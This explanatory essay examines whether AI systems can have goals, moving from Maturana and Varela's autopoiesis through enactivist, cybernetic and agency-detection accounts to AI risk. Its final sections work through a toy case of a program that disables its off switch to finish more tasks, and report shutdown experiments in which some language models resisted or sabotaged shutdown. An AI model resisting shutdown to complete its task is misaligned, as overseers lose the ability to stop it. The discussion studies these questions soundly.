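# Autopoiesis and the question of whether AI systems can have goals or agency

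## What Maturana said about living systems and machines

Two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, used the name autopoiesis for the way a living cell continually produces the parts that produce it. Some critics of AI risk arguments hold that only such a system can have goals of its own, so even a very capable AI system would be a tool and never an agent with aims opposed to ours. Their opponents answer that optimization, which adjusts a system until it scores well on some measure, can produce goal-directed behaviour in things that are not alive.

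In 1960 Maturana joined the medical school of the University of Chile in Santiago, where he helped teach general biology. His students kept asking what living systems had when they first appeared and have kept ever since. He could list features such as reproduction, heredity and growth, but he couldn't tell when the list was complete unless he already knew what a living system was. By 1969 his answer was that living systems produce their own components in a circular process. The name came later, from a friend's essay about Don Quixote's choice between the path of arms (praxis, or action) and the path of letters (poiesis, or production). Maturana added the Greek for "self" to "poiesis" to make "autopoiesis".

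### Self-production

Maturana and Varela (1980) define an autopoietic machine in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, in an essay they wrote in 1972 and first published in Chile as *De Máquinas y Seres Vivos* (On Machines and Living Beings). An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce components. Through their interactions, the components must regenerate the network that produced them. They must also make the machine a distinct thing in the space where they exist, with a boundary that the network itself produces.

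In a cell, DNA helps specify the proteins. Some of these proteins are enzymes, which help make more proteins, nucleic acids, fats and small molecules. The small molecules affect the speed of the reactions. Some of the products form the membrane, which keeps everything close enough together for the reactions to continue. If the processes stop, the relations between them vanish too. After absorbing a disturbance, a cell need not return to its earlier chemical state, as long as this circular production continues. Maturana and Varela therefore class autopoietic machines as homeostatic machines, which hold some variable steady. In an autopoietic machine, that variable is its own organization.

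A running car also consists of linked processes, but those processes don't make its pistons or tyres, which come from a factory. A crystal is not autopoietic either, because it is defined by the fixed position of its parts in a lattice and involves no production. Autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction yields a substance that speeds up the same reaction, comes closer, but the container supplies the boundary. For Maturana and Varela, a system is either autopoietic or not, so a machine that repaired a few of its own parts would not qualify. The ability to copy itself would not help. They treat reproduction as secondary because a unity must exist before it can be reproduced.

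The definition depends on a distinction between organization and structure. A system's organization is the set of relations between components that makes it a thing of a certain kind. Its structure is the actual components, with all their properties, and the actual relations between them at a given moment. A cell replaces its molecules throughout its life, so its structure keeps changing, but it remains a cell as long as its organization stays the same. In his introduction to the 1980 book, Maturana admits that he and Varela were only beginning to grasp this distinction when they wrote the essay and did not fully distinguish the two terms.

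Since organization consists of relations, the material of the parts matters only insofar as it allows those relations to hold. The combination of nucleic acids and proteins found on Earth may be one of several workable chemistries. Maturana and Varela also say that living systems are machines, meaning that no force from outside physics acts in them and that the relations between their parts explain them, as with any other machine. On this view, any physical system that is autopoietic is alive, whoever made it.

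Maturana and Varela expected some readers to find it unbelievable that anyone could manufacture a living thing. They reply that this view assumes, without demonstration, either that life is too complex for us to understand or that its principles are unknowable. They suspect the objection comes from a fear that our awe at life would disappear if someone could design it, which they call "nonsense". They also complain that critics add a new requirement each time someone proposes a synthetic system as living. The essay therefore leaves room for artificial life, but it requires a living system to be a unity in physical space. This would seem to exclude a cell simulated on a computer, because its membrane encloses nothing physical.

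### Four properties, and what they leave open

Maturana and Varela call a machine allopoietic if its operation produces something other than itself. A car factory is allopoietic, and on any ordinary reading, a program that turns questions into text is too. They say autopoietic machines have four properties that allopoietic machines lack.

- **Autonomy.** An autopoietic machine subordinates every change to the maintenance of its own organization, however profoundly the change transforms it otherwise.
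- **Individuality.** It keeps up an identity by continually producing itself. The identity of an allopoietic machine depends on an observer.
- **Its own boundary.** Its operation fixes what belongs to it. With an allopoietic machine, an observer settles this by choosing what to count as the input and output surfaces.
- **No inputs or outputs.** Outside events can disturb it, and it compensates with internal changes, but the pairing of a given disturbance with a given response belongs to the observer's account.

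The last item sounds odd, since cells take in food and expel waste. Maturana and Varela do not deny this, but they claim that a cell's own make-up, rather than any outside event, determines how it responds.

They add that an observer may still treat an autopoietic machine as an allopoietic one. A brewer can regard yeast as a device for turning sugar into alcohol, while the yeast goes on producing itself. How people use a machine is not part of its organization. This weakens the argument that because people build AI systems to serve them, those systems can only ever be tools. A better argument would have to look at how the system works.

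### Purpose as an observer's description

In the essay's chapter "Dispensability of Teleonomy", Maturana and Varela set out to show that biologists can say what a living system is without referring to teleonomy. Biologists use this word for the apparent purposefulness of organisms, which seem to carry out a project or program, without suggesting that a special life force lies behind it. The French biologist Jacques Monod had recently built an account of life around the concept.

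In Maturana and Varela's account, a description of a machine's organization gives the relations between its components and the rules for how they interact and change. Once the right conditions occur, the next state follows. The description includes no goal. An observer introduces one by using the machine or considering it within wider surroundings, and connecting its inputs with its outputs. Function also comes from an observer, who looks at a component and the whole it belongs to, and treats some state of the whole as the component's purpose. The component may directly cause that state, but the observer adds the idea that it was designed to do so.

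In his introduction, Maturana uses a schematic example to show that "control" is a relation an observer finds by comparing a part with the whole. Component A interacts with B, which triggers an interaction between B and C, and the production of D falls. Someone who sees the whole system may say that A controls the production of D, but only a series of local interactions took place. Maturana and Varela treat regulation, coding and information in the cell the same way, which put them at odds with most cyberneticians of the time.

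Stating a machine's purpose still has a modest use as shorthand, because it lets a listener imagine the machine without hearing about every part. But any machine that follows a predictable course can be described this way, and the description does not explain how the machine produces its behaviour. Maturana and Varela conclude that living systems are "purposeless systems".

Maturana and Varela notice that they are themselves an awkward case, because some organisms appear able to set a purpose in advance and then work towards it, as two authors do when they write a book. They attribute this to the way we talk about our actions, as they do in every other case, and the chapter contains no separate argument for it. A reader who thinks intentions cause actions will probably remain unconvinced.

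The word "subordinate" also raises a difficulty, because a cell that subordinates every change to maintaining its organization seems to have an aim after all. Maturana and Varela treat the subordination as a condition of existence: a cell whose changes did not preserve the network would disintegrate, so the cells we find are those whose changes preserve it. One can doubt whether this removes the purpose or only redescribes it. But they clearly apply their thesis to every machine, autopoietic or allopoietic, so for them purpose does not distinguish the living from the non-living.

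### The later statements on robots

When Maturana returned to the subject of machines in the 1990s, he emphasized ancestry. His 1997 essay *Metadesign* treats both organisms and robots as structure-determined systems, meaning that an outside event can only trigger changes that the system's own structure determines. They differ in how they came to fit their surroundings. An engineer arranges a robot's parts to suit a setting that someone has also planned, while an organism belongs to a lineage whose bodies and surroundings changed together over many generations. He therefore calls robots "ahistorical".

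It is unclear how much of the difference Maturana still attributed to autopoiesis, because two neighbouring sentences conflict. In the first, he writes that history distinguishes living systems from robots and that autopoiesis does not. In the next, he writes that the basic difference is history and "not only" the robots' lack of autopoiesis. On either reading, autopoiesis is not the whole difference. The appeal to history also has a weakness when applied to current AI. Engineers set up a training process in which a long sequence of small adjustments shapes what a neural network does, rather than laying out its parts one by one.

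Maturana still thought robots could do harm. He imagines a robot that behaves just as we do and shows emotions, self-consciousness and autonomous rational thought. He says it would still be a robot because of the history of its body, but such robots might replace us, and humanity might become extinct as other species have. He adds, "I do not want that to happen". Earlier in the essay he rejects the view that machines will come alive and supplant us as the natural outcome of progress. The two passages are consistent if he meant that our replacement is possible but not inevitable. He thought people can build whatever they choose to design, as long as the design respects how things work in the relevant domain, so he wanted them to ask what they desire.

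Maturana went further a few years later in *The origin and conservation of self-consciousness* (Maturana Romesín, 2005), which takes up four questions from his friend Heinz von Foerster, a leading figure in cybernetics. One was whether robots can operate as self-conscious entities. Maturana said they can, if people build them in the right way and they have the right history of interactions.

That answer rests on Maturana's unusual account of self-consciousness. He locates it in relations between organisms rather than in the brain, though he agrees that the brain is necessary. When a mother hands her child a ball and says "take the ball", the ball becomes an object for the child through what they do together. The child's nose and feet become objects in the same way during play, and eventually the child itself does too. Self-consciousness occurs when the child distinguishes its own act of distinguishing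 itself. All this happens in language, which for Maturana begins well before speech and consists of coordinating actions with others and then coordinating those coordinations.

Robots could take the same route. They would need a plastic structure, meaning one that their interactions can change, and they would need to interact with one another until they developed shared coordinated activities, then language, and within language a distinction of self. Maturana does not include self-production among these requirements. He still thinks human beings are special because of their history. People design robots from scratch for a specified setting, whereas humans descend from ancestors who lived in language and in families centred on love. His main question is whether we want to create such robots, and for what purpose.

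Maturana's fullest published remarks on how to build one come from a conversation with Ignacio Muñoz-Cristi, who worked with him. It was published in English in 2025 and in Portuguese in 2026, but *Antroporrobótica, robótica de décima geração e habitar humano* (Muñoz-Cristi, 2026) places it nineteen years earlier, in about 2007. In the conversation, Maturana mentions a fire that had destroyed his laboratory in 2006, which fits that date. He was therefore not commenting on anything like today's language models.

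Maturana used the term "tenth-generation computer" for an autonomous robot that would operate as a nervous system does, not as a living being does. He regarded the nervous system as a closed network in which changes of activity lead only to further changes of activity. In his view, the network links what happens at the senses to what happens at the muscles, and it contains no representation of the world. He suggested that engineers could imitate it with a network of nonlinear oscillators in a body with sensors and moving parts. Two such robots carrying objects around a room might begin to coordinate their carrying. With enough plasticity, they would at some point coordinate that coordination, and language would appear. He expected change to become "explosively exponential" once robots had enough variable structure.

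In 1972 Maturana used "autonomous" only for autopoietic machines. In this conversation he uses it for a robot that is not alive, and he seems to mean that the robot moves and changes according to its own internal dynamics. This looser sense is the relevant one for anyone worried about losing control of a machine.

When Muñoz-Cristi asked whether people might create monsters by mistreating self-conscious robots, Maturana agreed. He said the fundamental problem with robots was to identify the fuse, the element that makes the robot die if its operation passes a certain limit. He had little confidence in rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, because any law can be broken. Designers might instead make a loving relation part of the robot's makeup. But someone could always change the design, which Muñoz-Cristi records him calling the great risk.

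The conversation is weak evidence of what engineers can build. Maturana says that he never worked out a proper design, his early sketches burned in the fire, and a later plan for a prototype never produced one. The conversation also leaves out experience. In *The Easy Problem of Conscious, Emotioning-Languaging Robots*, a 2025 commentary, Villalobos and Cea object that it is unclear whether robots of this kind would feel anything. The conversation is better evidence of what Maturana believed, because it agrees well with the two earlier texts. He saw nothing that would prevent a non-living machine from acting independently or becoming dangerous.

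### The premise that Maturana rejected

The later argument from autopoiesis concludes that AI systems have no goals of their own because they do not produce themselves. Maturana's work supports the claim that they do not produce themselves, at least for current AI systems. But the conclusion also needs the premise that self-production gives a system its own purposes. Maturana rejected this premise with Varela in 1972 and again in 1980, when he called notions of purpose, function and goal "unnecessary and misleading".

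The premise comes from enactivism, the school in which Varela later traced purpose to the self-production of organisms. The biologist Johannes Jaeger relies on a similar premise when he argues that AI systems are not agents. Other readers of Maturana have resisted this reasoning. Villalobos and Ward (2016), in *Lived experience and cognitive science reappraising enactivism’s jonasian turn*, prefer a Maturanian framework to the enactivists' reliance on the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose inferences they regard as anthropomorphic.

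The premise could be true even though Maturana rejected it, and Varela may have had good reasons to change his position. But the definition of autopoiesis does not imply the premise, so its defenders need a separate argument for it. Anyone who accepts Maturana's view of purpose cannot use it against AI systems alone, because on that view an observer who says a chess program is trying to win is doing the same thing as one who says a cat is trying to catch a bird.

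## The argument that only self-producing systems have goals of their own

To get from autopoiesis to a conclusion about AI, one has to add the premise that Maturana rejected. The full argument then runs as follows:

1. A system has intrinsic goals, meaning goals that come from its own organization and not from a designer or user, only if it produces and maintains itself.
2. Only a system with intrinsic goals can be an agent.
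3. AI systems do not produce themselves, and as algorithms they never will.
4. So AI systems are not agents, and will not become agents as long as they are algorithms.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject at least one of its three premises. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) gives the fullest defence of all three.

### Jaeger's case

In Jaeger's account, an organism lives off a flow of energy, as a hurricane or a candle flame does, but it uses some of that energy to build constraints, which are things that narrow what a process can do. An enzyme is a constraint because it steers the chemicals in a cell towards some reactions rather than others, and those reactions help to make more enzymes. A system has organizational closure when each of its constraints comes from another and also helps to produce another, so that its processes depend on one another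 for their existence. Jaeger holds that this closure makes a cell autopoietic.

A cell that stopped rebuilding its constraints would fall apart. Jaeger concludes that its primary goal is to stay alive, and that nobody gave it this goal. Its other goals serve the first one, which is why a bacterium has to tell nutrients from toxins. He adds that the laws of physics do not fully determine which constraints an organism will build next, so it has some room to determine itself. Even if he is right, being unpredictable is different from having a goal, so the argument rests mainly on the drive to stay alive.

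An algorithm works towards a target function that scores its results. A person chose that function, the data and the computing environment. Jaeger accepts that a large language model's task is very broad and that its designers specify it only indirectly, but he thinks the model still has no goals of its own because the task came from them.

He also notes that engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. Its DNA specifies enzymes, and enzymes read and copy the DNA, but they work only after folding into shape in a chemical environment that the whole cell maintains. Jaeger doesn't think that putting a program into a robot removes this difference, since engineers also supply the sensors and motors. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, endorse a similar point in an argument about consciousness: a robot's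 sensors turn light and pressure into numbers by a scheme that someone else calibrated, and the program handles only those numbers.

In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger puts more weight on energy and judgement. He says a flame only dissipates energy, whereas an organism reinvests it in its own organization. Because an organism has to work to keep existing, some things are good for it and others bad. He says of computers, "Nothing is good or bad for them." He accepts that someone may eventually build hardware that manufactures itself, but he thinks this is far off and would need a radically different design. His argument is about how computers work, not how well they perform, so the rapid improvement of AI systems since 2023 does not refute it.

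### From a closed circle to a purpose

The argument from self-production to goals comes from the enactivists. In *Life and mind* (2004), Evan Thompson, a philosopher who wrote a book with Varela, describes how Varela came to accept it. Varela still resisted any talk of purposes in the early 1990s, and when Thompson pressed him by email in June 1999, he was "still quite suspicious". By December he had decided that "in a funny way you do recover a full fledged teleology", meaning that organisms have real purposes. Varela published this view in a 2002 essay with Andreas Weber, but did not mention that he had changed his mind.

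The enactivists' standard example is a bacterium in water where sugar is more concentrated in one direction. It tumbles until it happens to point towards more sugar, then swims forward. Its sensing and movement depend on each other, and this loop helps to keep the cell going. Sucrose is the same molecule whether or not any bacteria exist, but it is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. Thompson concludes that the bacterium brings significance into its surroundings, which he sums up as "Living is sense-making".

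Thompson also tries to reconcile Varela's later view with his earlier one. He says that a description of the autopoietic organization still includes no purpose, because purpose arises only when an actual organism interacts with an environment. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the two views, but it implies that self-production alone is not enough for purpose and that something about the interaction has to supply it.

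Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, argue that the enactivists have not found anything that makes an organism directed towards its environment. They compare an arrow, which has a beginning, an end and a direction, with a circle, which has none of these. The bacterium's loop runs from movement, through the environment, to sensation and back to movement. Every part is equally a link, so nothing in the loop singles out the environment as the target. We naturally see an organism as directed towards the environment because we stand there when we watch it.

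The enactivists could answer that a bacterium responds to sugar and ignores most other things. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame is selective too. It needs oxygen but cannot use argon, and it and the surrounding air change each other. Yet nobody concludes that the flame is looking for oxygen. Villalobos and Ward allow that closure and selectivity might produce a purpose in combination, but since neither does so alone, they think the enactivists need to explain why the two together would.

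Jaeger's account does separate the candle from the cell, because a flame does not build its own wick or wax, but it does not explain why this difference should give the cell a purpose. The better reply uses adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect that it is drifting towards breakdown and correct this in time. Ezequiel Di Paolo introduced the idea in 2005, and Villalobos and Ward mention it but choose not to discuss it. Di Paolo thought autopoiesis alone was not enough to support purposes. A system either is autopoietic or is not, so autopoiesis cannot make one living state better than another. An adaptive bacterium turns away from a poison before the poison kills it, whereas a flame that runs short of oxygen just shrinks.

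Enactivists add that life is precarious, meaning that a cell's processes would run down if the rest of the network stopped renewing them. There is therefore a real difference between conditions in which the cell lasts and those in which it doesn't, and an adaptive cell responds to that difference. I think that is enough to say that the cell's self-production is directed toward the cell's survival.

 

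In this reply, the direction comes from regulation, which engineers routinely build into things that do not produce themselves. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low also detects a drift towards failure and corrects it. Enactivists can answer that a designer chose which battery level counts as too low, while a cell's limits follow from what it needs to exist. That difference is real, but it shows at most that adaptive self-production is sufficient for having goals. The argument against AI agency requires it to be necessary as well, which the study of bacteria cannot establish. Reserving the term "intrinsic goal" for goals that arise from self-production would make it necessary by definition, but it would then be much less obvious that an agent needs intrinsic goals.

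Weber and Varela also appeal to experience. They argue that we know what a purpose is from our own wish to go on living, and so we can recognize one in a bacterium that swims away from a repellent. Thompson doubts that single cells are conscious. If he is right, the bacterium lacks the experience through which we know our own purposes, and the comparison is much weaker.

### Where a goal came from

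Jaeger denies that algorithms are agents because they always act on behalf of whoever set their goals. One can object that the origin of a goal does not determine whose goal it is now. Evolution shaped the bacterium's response to sugar, as Jaeger says. Suppose an engineer assembled a living bacterium, molecule by molecule, to clean up oil spills. Its tendency to swim towards oil would have come from the engineer, but it would feed and maintain itself like any other bacterium, so Jaeger would presumably have to count it as an agent.

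Jaeger's remarks in the Brain Inspired interview suggest a reply. He argues that natural selection could not have produced the most basic kind of agency, because selection needs organisms that already maintain themselves and sometimes do something new. The drive to persist came with self-construction, and evolution later supplied ways of satisfying it. On this view, a goal belongs to an organism because the organism's existence depends on it, however the goal arose. A bacterium dies if it finds no food, whereas losing a game has no effect on a chess program. Jaeger also points out that people can store an algorithm, erase it and load it again without changing how it performs.

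Jaeger's comparison is slightly unfair, because a stored algorithm is like a genome sequence on file, and neither uses energy. A running computer uses energy and stops without it, but it does not use that energy to rebuild itself, so Jaeger's main contrast still holds.

A bigger difficulty is that organisms often pursue goals that do not help them survive. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring, relatives or other members of the species, and treats human suicide as a special exception. But the benefit to relatives explains why selection favoured stinging, which places the source of the goal in evolutionary history rather than in the bee's own continued existence. People also die for causes, and we do not think this makes them any less agents.

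Jaeger could say that an agent must have a stake in its own existence, even though some of its goals do not help it survive. He would then need to explain why a being must care about surviving in order to pursue anything else. Without that explanation, the requirement seems only to describe the agents we already know.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, work in the same biological tradition and draw finer distinctions. They use "autonomy" to mean that a system regenerates its own constraints and "goal-directedness" to mean that it maintains whatever keeps it viable. On the biological route they study, agency begins when the system also anticipates possible futures and adjusts how it interacts with its environment accordingly. They hold that an artifact's purposes usually come from outside and an organism's from within, but they do not think this test alone can separate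 every organism from every possible machine. Jaeger's requirement is more plausible as an account of biological agency than as a condition for steering events towards an outcome.

### A robot that replaces its own parts

Hardly anyone thinks that present AI systems produce themselves in Maturana and Varela's sense, but people disagree about whether AI systems could. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes an imaginary robot that he thinks engineers could build with standard tools. It runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When it detects a fault in a part, such as its left leg, it orders a new one, checks that it is compatible, releases the old part and fits the replacement. It has three processors, so two can keep it running while it waits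 to replace the third. Sensors detect light through cracks in its plastic shell, and the robot replaces damaged pieces.

The robot satisfies some elements of Maturana and Varela's definition, quoted in *Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory* (2010), better than others.

| Element of the definition | What the robot does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Processes that produce the components | Orders, checks and fits finished parts | Fails, unless fitting a part counts as producing it |
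| Components that regenerate the network that produced them | Uses its working parts to install further parts | Partial, because the network that produces the parts includes outside factories |
| Continuous regeneration | Replaces parts when they fail | Doubtful, though a modified robot could renew its coating constantly |
| A boundary that the network itself produces | Inspects and repairs a shell that a factory made | Partial |

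Schwitzgebel answers some of these doubts. People also depend on vitamins and amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and sometimes order them online. The robot could join three modules to make a leg, which would be manufacture in a minimal sense. If regeneration has to be continuous, the robot could live in an acidic place and constantly coat its shell with lacquer from a refillable bag.

The comparison with vitamins is the weakest of these answers. A cell takes in small molecules and builds its own enzymes, including the ones that do the building, whereas the robot takes in finished motors and processors and could not make the magnets it uses to attach them. In this respect it is like Maturana and Varela's car, even though it does its own repairs. Schwitzgebel goes further and suggests that his desktop computer may already be minimally autopoietic, partly because it sometimes gets him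 to install new hardware. By that standard, a car with a warning light could also count as autopoietic, and the concept would no longer separate cells from the machines that Maturana and Varela meant to exclude.

The robot example still shows what is missing. If a group of robots also ran the mines, factories and power plants that made their parts, the group would come much closer to meeting the definition. Their programs could be quite ordinary, with software and hardware as separate as they are now. Jaeger has good reason to call such a system a remote prospect, but that does not show that a system controlled by algorithms could never produce itself.

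### Whether a simulation would count

One might try to avoid the factories by creating a self-producing system inside a computer, and Jaeger concedes that this is possible up to a point. Cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules, can generate self-producing patterns. He also accepts that programs that redefine their own rules can capture the circular dynamics of closure. But he draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen to argue that a simulation of an organism will always be incomplete.

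Rosen compared abstract diagrams of organisms and machines. He argued that every process that makes something in an organism is itself a product of the organism, whereas explaining a machine eventually requires looking outside it. He concluded that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot simulate systems with this complete closure. Thompson reports a further argument that all autopoietic systems belong to the class Rosen studied, which would extend the result to every living cell. But Thompson qualifies the consequence with "if Rosen is right".

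Rosen's argument remains in dispute. In the Brain Inspired interview, Jaeger says Rosen's diagram did not fit a real cell and had mathematical complications. He credits the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr with a corrected version, but says nobody has yet found a good way to turn such diagrams into working dynamical models. He also thinks many critics misread Rosen as saying that computation is useless for studying life. On Jaeger's reading, Rosen meant only that no model can capture everything an organism might do in the future.

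This weaker claim is easier to believe, but it does little to support the argument about agency. Models of hurricanes are also incomplete. To rule out artificial agents, one would have to show that simulations leave out what gives an organism its goals, and Rosen's result does not show this. A machine might also have goals without completely simulating any organism.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden objects more directly to virtual life. In "Is Metabolism Necessary?" (1998), she treats metabolism as part of what it means to be alive and distinguishes three senses of "metabolism". The weakest would let purely virtual creatures count as living. The strongest involves budgeting energy through fairly complex exchanges, which a creature that exists only in software does not do, however closely it imitates an organism that does. In "Autopoiesis and Life" (2000), she applies similar reasoning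 to Maturana and Varela, whose requirement that cells exist in physical space rules out virtual cells.

Boden's objection does not depend on Rosen's mathematics, and it works well against the view that a program could be alive just by simulating a cell. It applies less well to machines with bodies. Some robots without biochemistry might be alive under her intermediate sense of metabolism, and a network of robots that built its own hardware would produce itself in physical space.

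## Goal-directed behaviour without life, and what it means for AI risk

Jaeger claims that only living things are agents, and concludes that debate and regulation should deal with the dangers of present, narrow AI, such as programs that pass for people. He calls regulation "urgent and indispensable", but he considers it extremely unlikely that an autonomous system will escape human control.

Even if Jaeger is right about agency, his conclusion about risk follows only if a machine must be an agent in his sense to work against people. People who worry about losing control of AI usually deny this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency as observable goal-directed behaviour, in which a system keeps steering events towards a particular outcome despite obstacles. For example, a chess program works towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. The opponent can predict this, and will probably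 lose, without deciding whether the program wants to win.

This reply is compatible with Maturana's view that purposes belong to an observer's description, because the description only has to predict what the system will do when conditions change. But the reply needs a definition of goal-directed behaviour narrow enough to exclude things like rivers. A river winds around hills and reaches the sea, but hardly anyone thinks it is trying to get there.

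### Two definitions that leave life out

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) considered only how a thing's output relates to its input, regardless of what the thing is made of. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. They called machines such as target-seeking torpedoes "intrinsically purposeful". A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense, even though its maker had a purpose, because its hands move towards no final condition.

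The torpedo works by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the machine does next. If it veers to the left of a ship, signals from the ship turn it to the right. If the corrections are too strong, the torpedo swings further each time and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths. The researchers therefore thought the same analysis of purpose could apply to both machines and organisms.

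In the 1943 account, "intrinsically" means that goal-seeking is part of how the machine runs, whoever built it. Jaeger would say that the torpedo's goal came from the navy. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, makes the related point that feedback explains how a system pursues a target once it has one, but not how one target rather than another comes to matter. This is a real gap in the 1943 account, but it does not make the torpedo any less dangerous.

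A thermostat with its heater also meets the 1943 definition, since the gap between the actual and the chosen temperature controls the heating. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent more strictly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

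They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the floor is icy, so the mouse slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it will start going left.

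The same method can separate ends from means. The mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position didn't affect whether it gets the cheese, so its position is only a means.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, for most programs trained by trial and error, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished program, which no longer learns. This is close to Jaeger's view that the goals come from outside the system. But Kenton and colleagues conclude that anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour should often examine the process that created a system as well as the system itself, and they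 warn that such behaviour can go wrong in conditions the designers did not foresee.

A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools and shows it the results. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that even without further tuning, a model can act in a goal-directed way if the program supplies the goal as text at each step. If the goal is to make software pass its tests, for example, each failed test changes what the model writes next, which is negative feedback.

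It can also pass the stricter test, at least within a task. Suppose someone alters a command so that it deletes files instead of saving them. The model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training) stay fixed, but its next output depends on text that includes the result of the command. A capable model that reads that the file was deleted will use another command. It may fail if the text contains no sign of the change, but a person without that information would fail too.

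Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on this definition and treat agency as a matter of degree. They place language models between thermostats, which cannot adapt, and people, who can rethink a whole strategy. They also distinguish autonomy in choosing means from autonomy in choosing ends. Jaeger's argument concerns ends, whereas the argument about risk requires only that a system find its own means, since the means may cause the harm.

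### Staying on in order to finish

Continuing to operate would help a system achieve almost any goal. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this argument, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," but thinks the argument rests on contested assumptions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treats self-preservation as an instrumental goal, meaning one that matters only because it helps achieve something else.

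A program could resist being switched off even if it has no metabolism and its objective gives no value to its own existence. Suppose it scores one point for each task it finishes, out of ten, and chooses whatever gives the highest score on average. There is a 50% chance that its operator will switch it off after the fifth task. If the program leaves the switch alone, it finishes five tasks half the time and ten tasks half the time, which averages 7.5. If it skips one task to disable the switch, it finishes nine, so it will disable the switch.

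Suppose the objective also subtracts 2 for interfering with the switch. Interfering then yields 7, so the program leaves the switch alone. Any penalty above 1.5 would have this effect. Moving the possible switch-off to after the tenth task would too, because the program would then lose a task by interfering and gain nothing. But if the penalty of 2 applies only half the time, perhaps because the operator often fails to notice, interfering yields 8 on average and the program interferes again.

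The tendency therefore depends on the whole objective, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) also argues. Staying on may help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, so predicting whether a system would resist shutdown requires knowing all its goals and their weights. Thorstad adds that arguments about existential risk need the stronger claim that systems would resist shutdown even when their actions were leading to catastrophe. But a catastrophe would hinder many of the goals a system might have.

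Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects from staying on will reliably act to prevent its shutdown. One condition is that the agent cares only about the outcome, not about whether it tampered with the button. The penalty in the example breaks this condition. Self-preservation is therefore avoidable, but designers have to build in something that prevents it.

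In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) disputes this argument from an autopoietic perspective. He accepts that an AI system can form goals that serve a user's goal, but denies that it would converge on survival or power. A system that tried to maximize a single number would have to examine far too many possible futures. He estimates that even chess has about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences of moves. A machine bent on removing every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots and endless other obstacles. He argues that language models avoid this problem by choosing steps that seem plausible given human writing, which makes atrocities implausible.

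This is a good objection to a machine that plans for everything, but the program in the example faces one obstacle, which it knows about in advance. Chess programs also beat people without examining every sequence of moves. Human writing offers less protection than Heylighen suggests, because the people who write it are organisms that want to live, and their stories are full of characters who resist being stopped.

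### An experiment on shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported in 2025 that some language models sabotaged a shutdown to finish a task. A team at Google DeepMind then ran a similar experiment, described in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, in which the model Gemini 2.5 Pro had to collect a series of maths problems, one at a time, and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the model's next request would shut the machine down. If the model obeyed, it could never submit its answers.

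The team ran 1,000 episodes of each version and counted the model as complying only if it immediately made the next request.

| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Instructions warn that a shutdown notice may appear and tell the model to comply | 84% |
| Instructions say that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it after its deletion | 100% |
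| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates how often the model resisted shutdown, because the team also counted harmless delays, such as submitting early or saving its work, as failures to comply. But in some episodes the model did try to disable the shutdown. When it failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the task or save its progress. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in every episode once the instructions were clear.

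Google DeepMind's team concluded that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance. The user had set a task and also told the model to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without saying which instruction took priority. If the model had a strong drive to survive, the threat of deletion should have revealed it. The team says a mild preference for survival could still exist, because the setting was too noisy to detect one. In a third of the non-compliant episodes without a warning, and in 89% of those with one, Gemini's reasoning also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle.

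The version with the late shutdown in effect tests whether staying on is a means or an end, like the test with the mouse. The resistance disappeared once shutdown no longer interfered with the task. This counts against a survival drive, but it is what instrumental self-preservation predicts, because staying on would then be only a means to completing the task.

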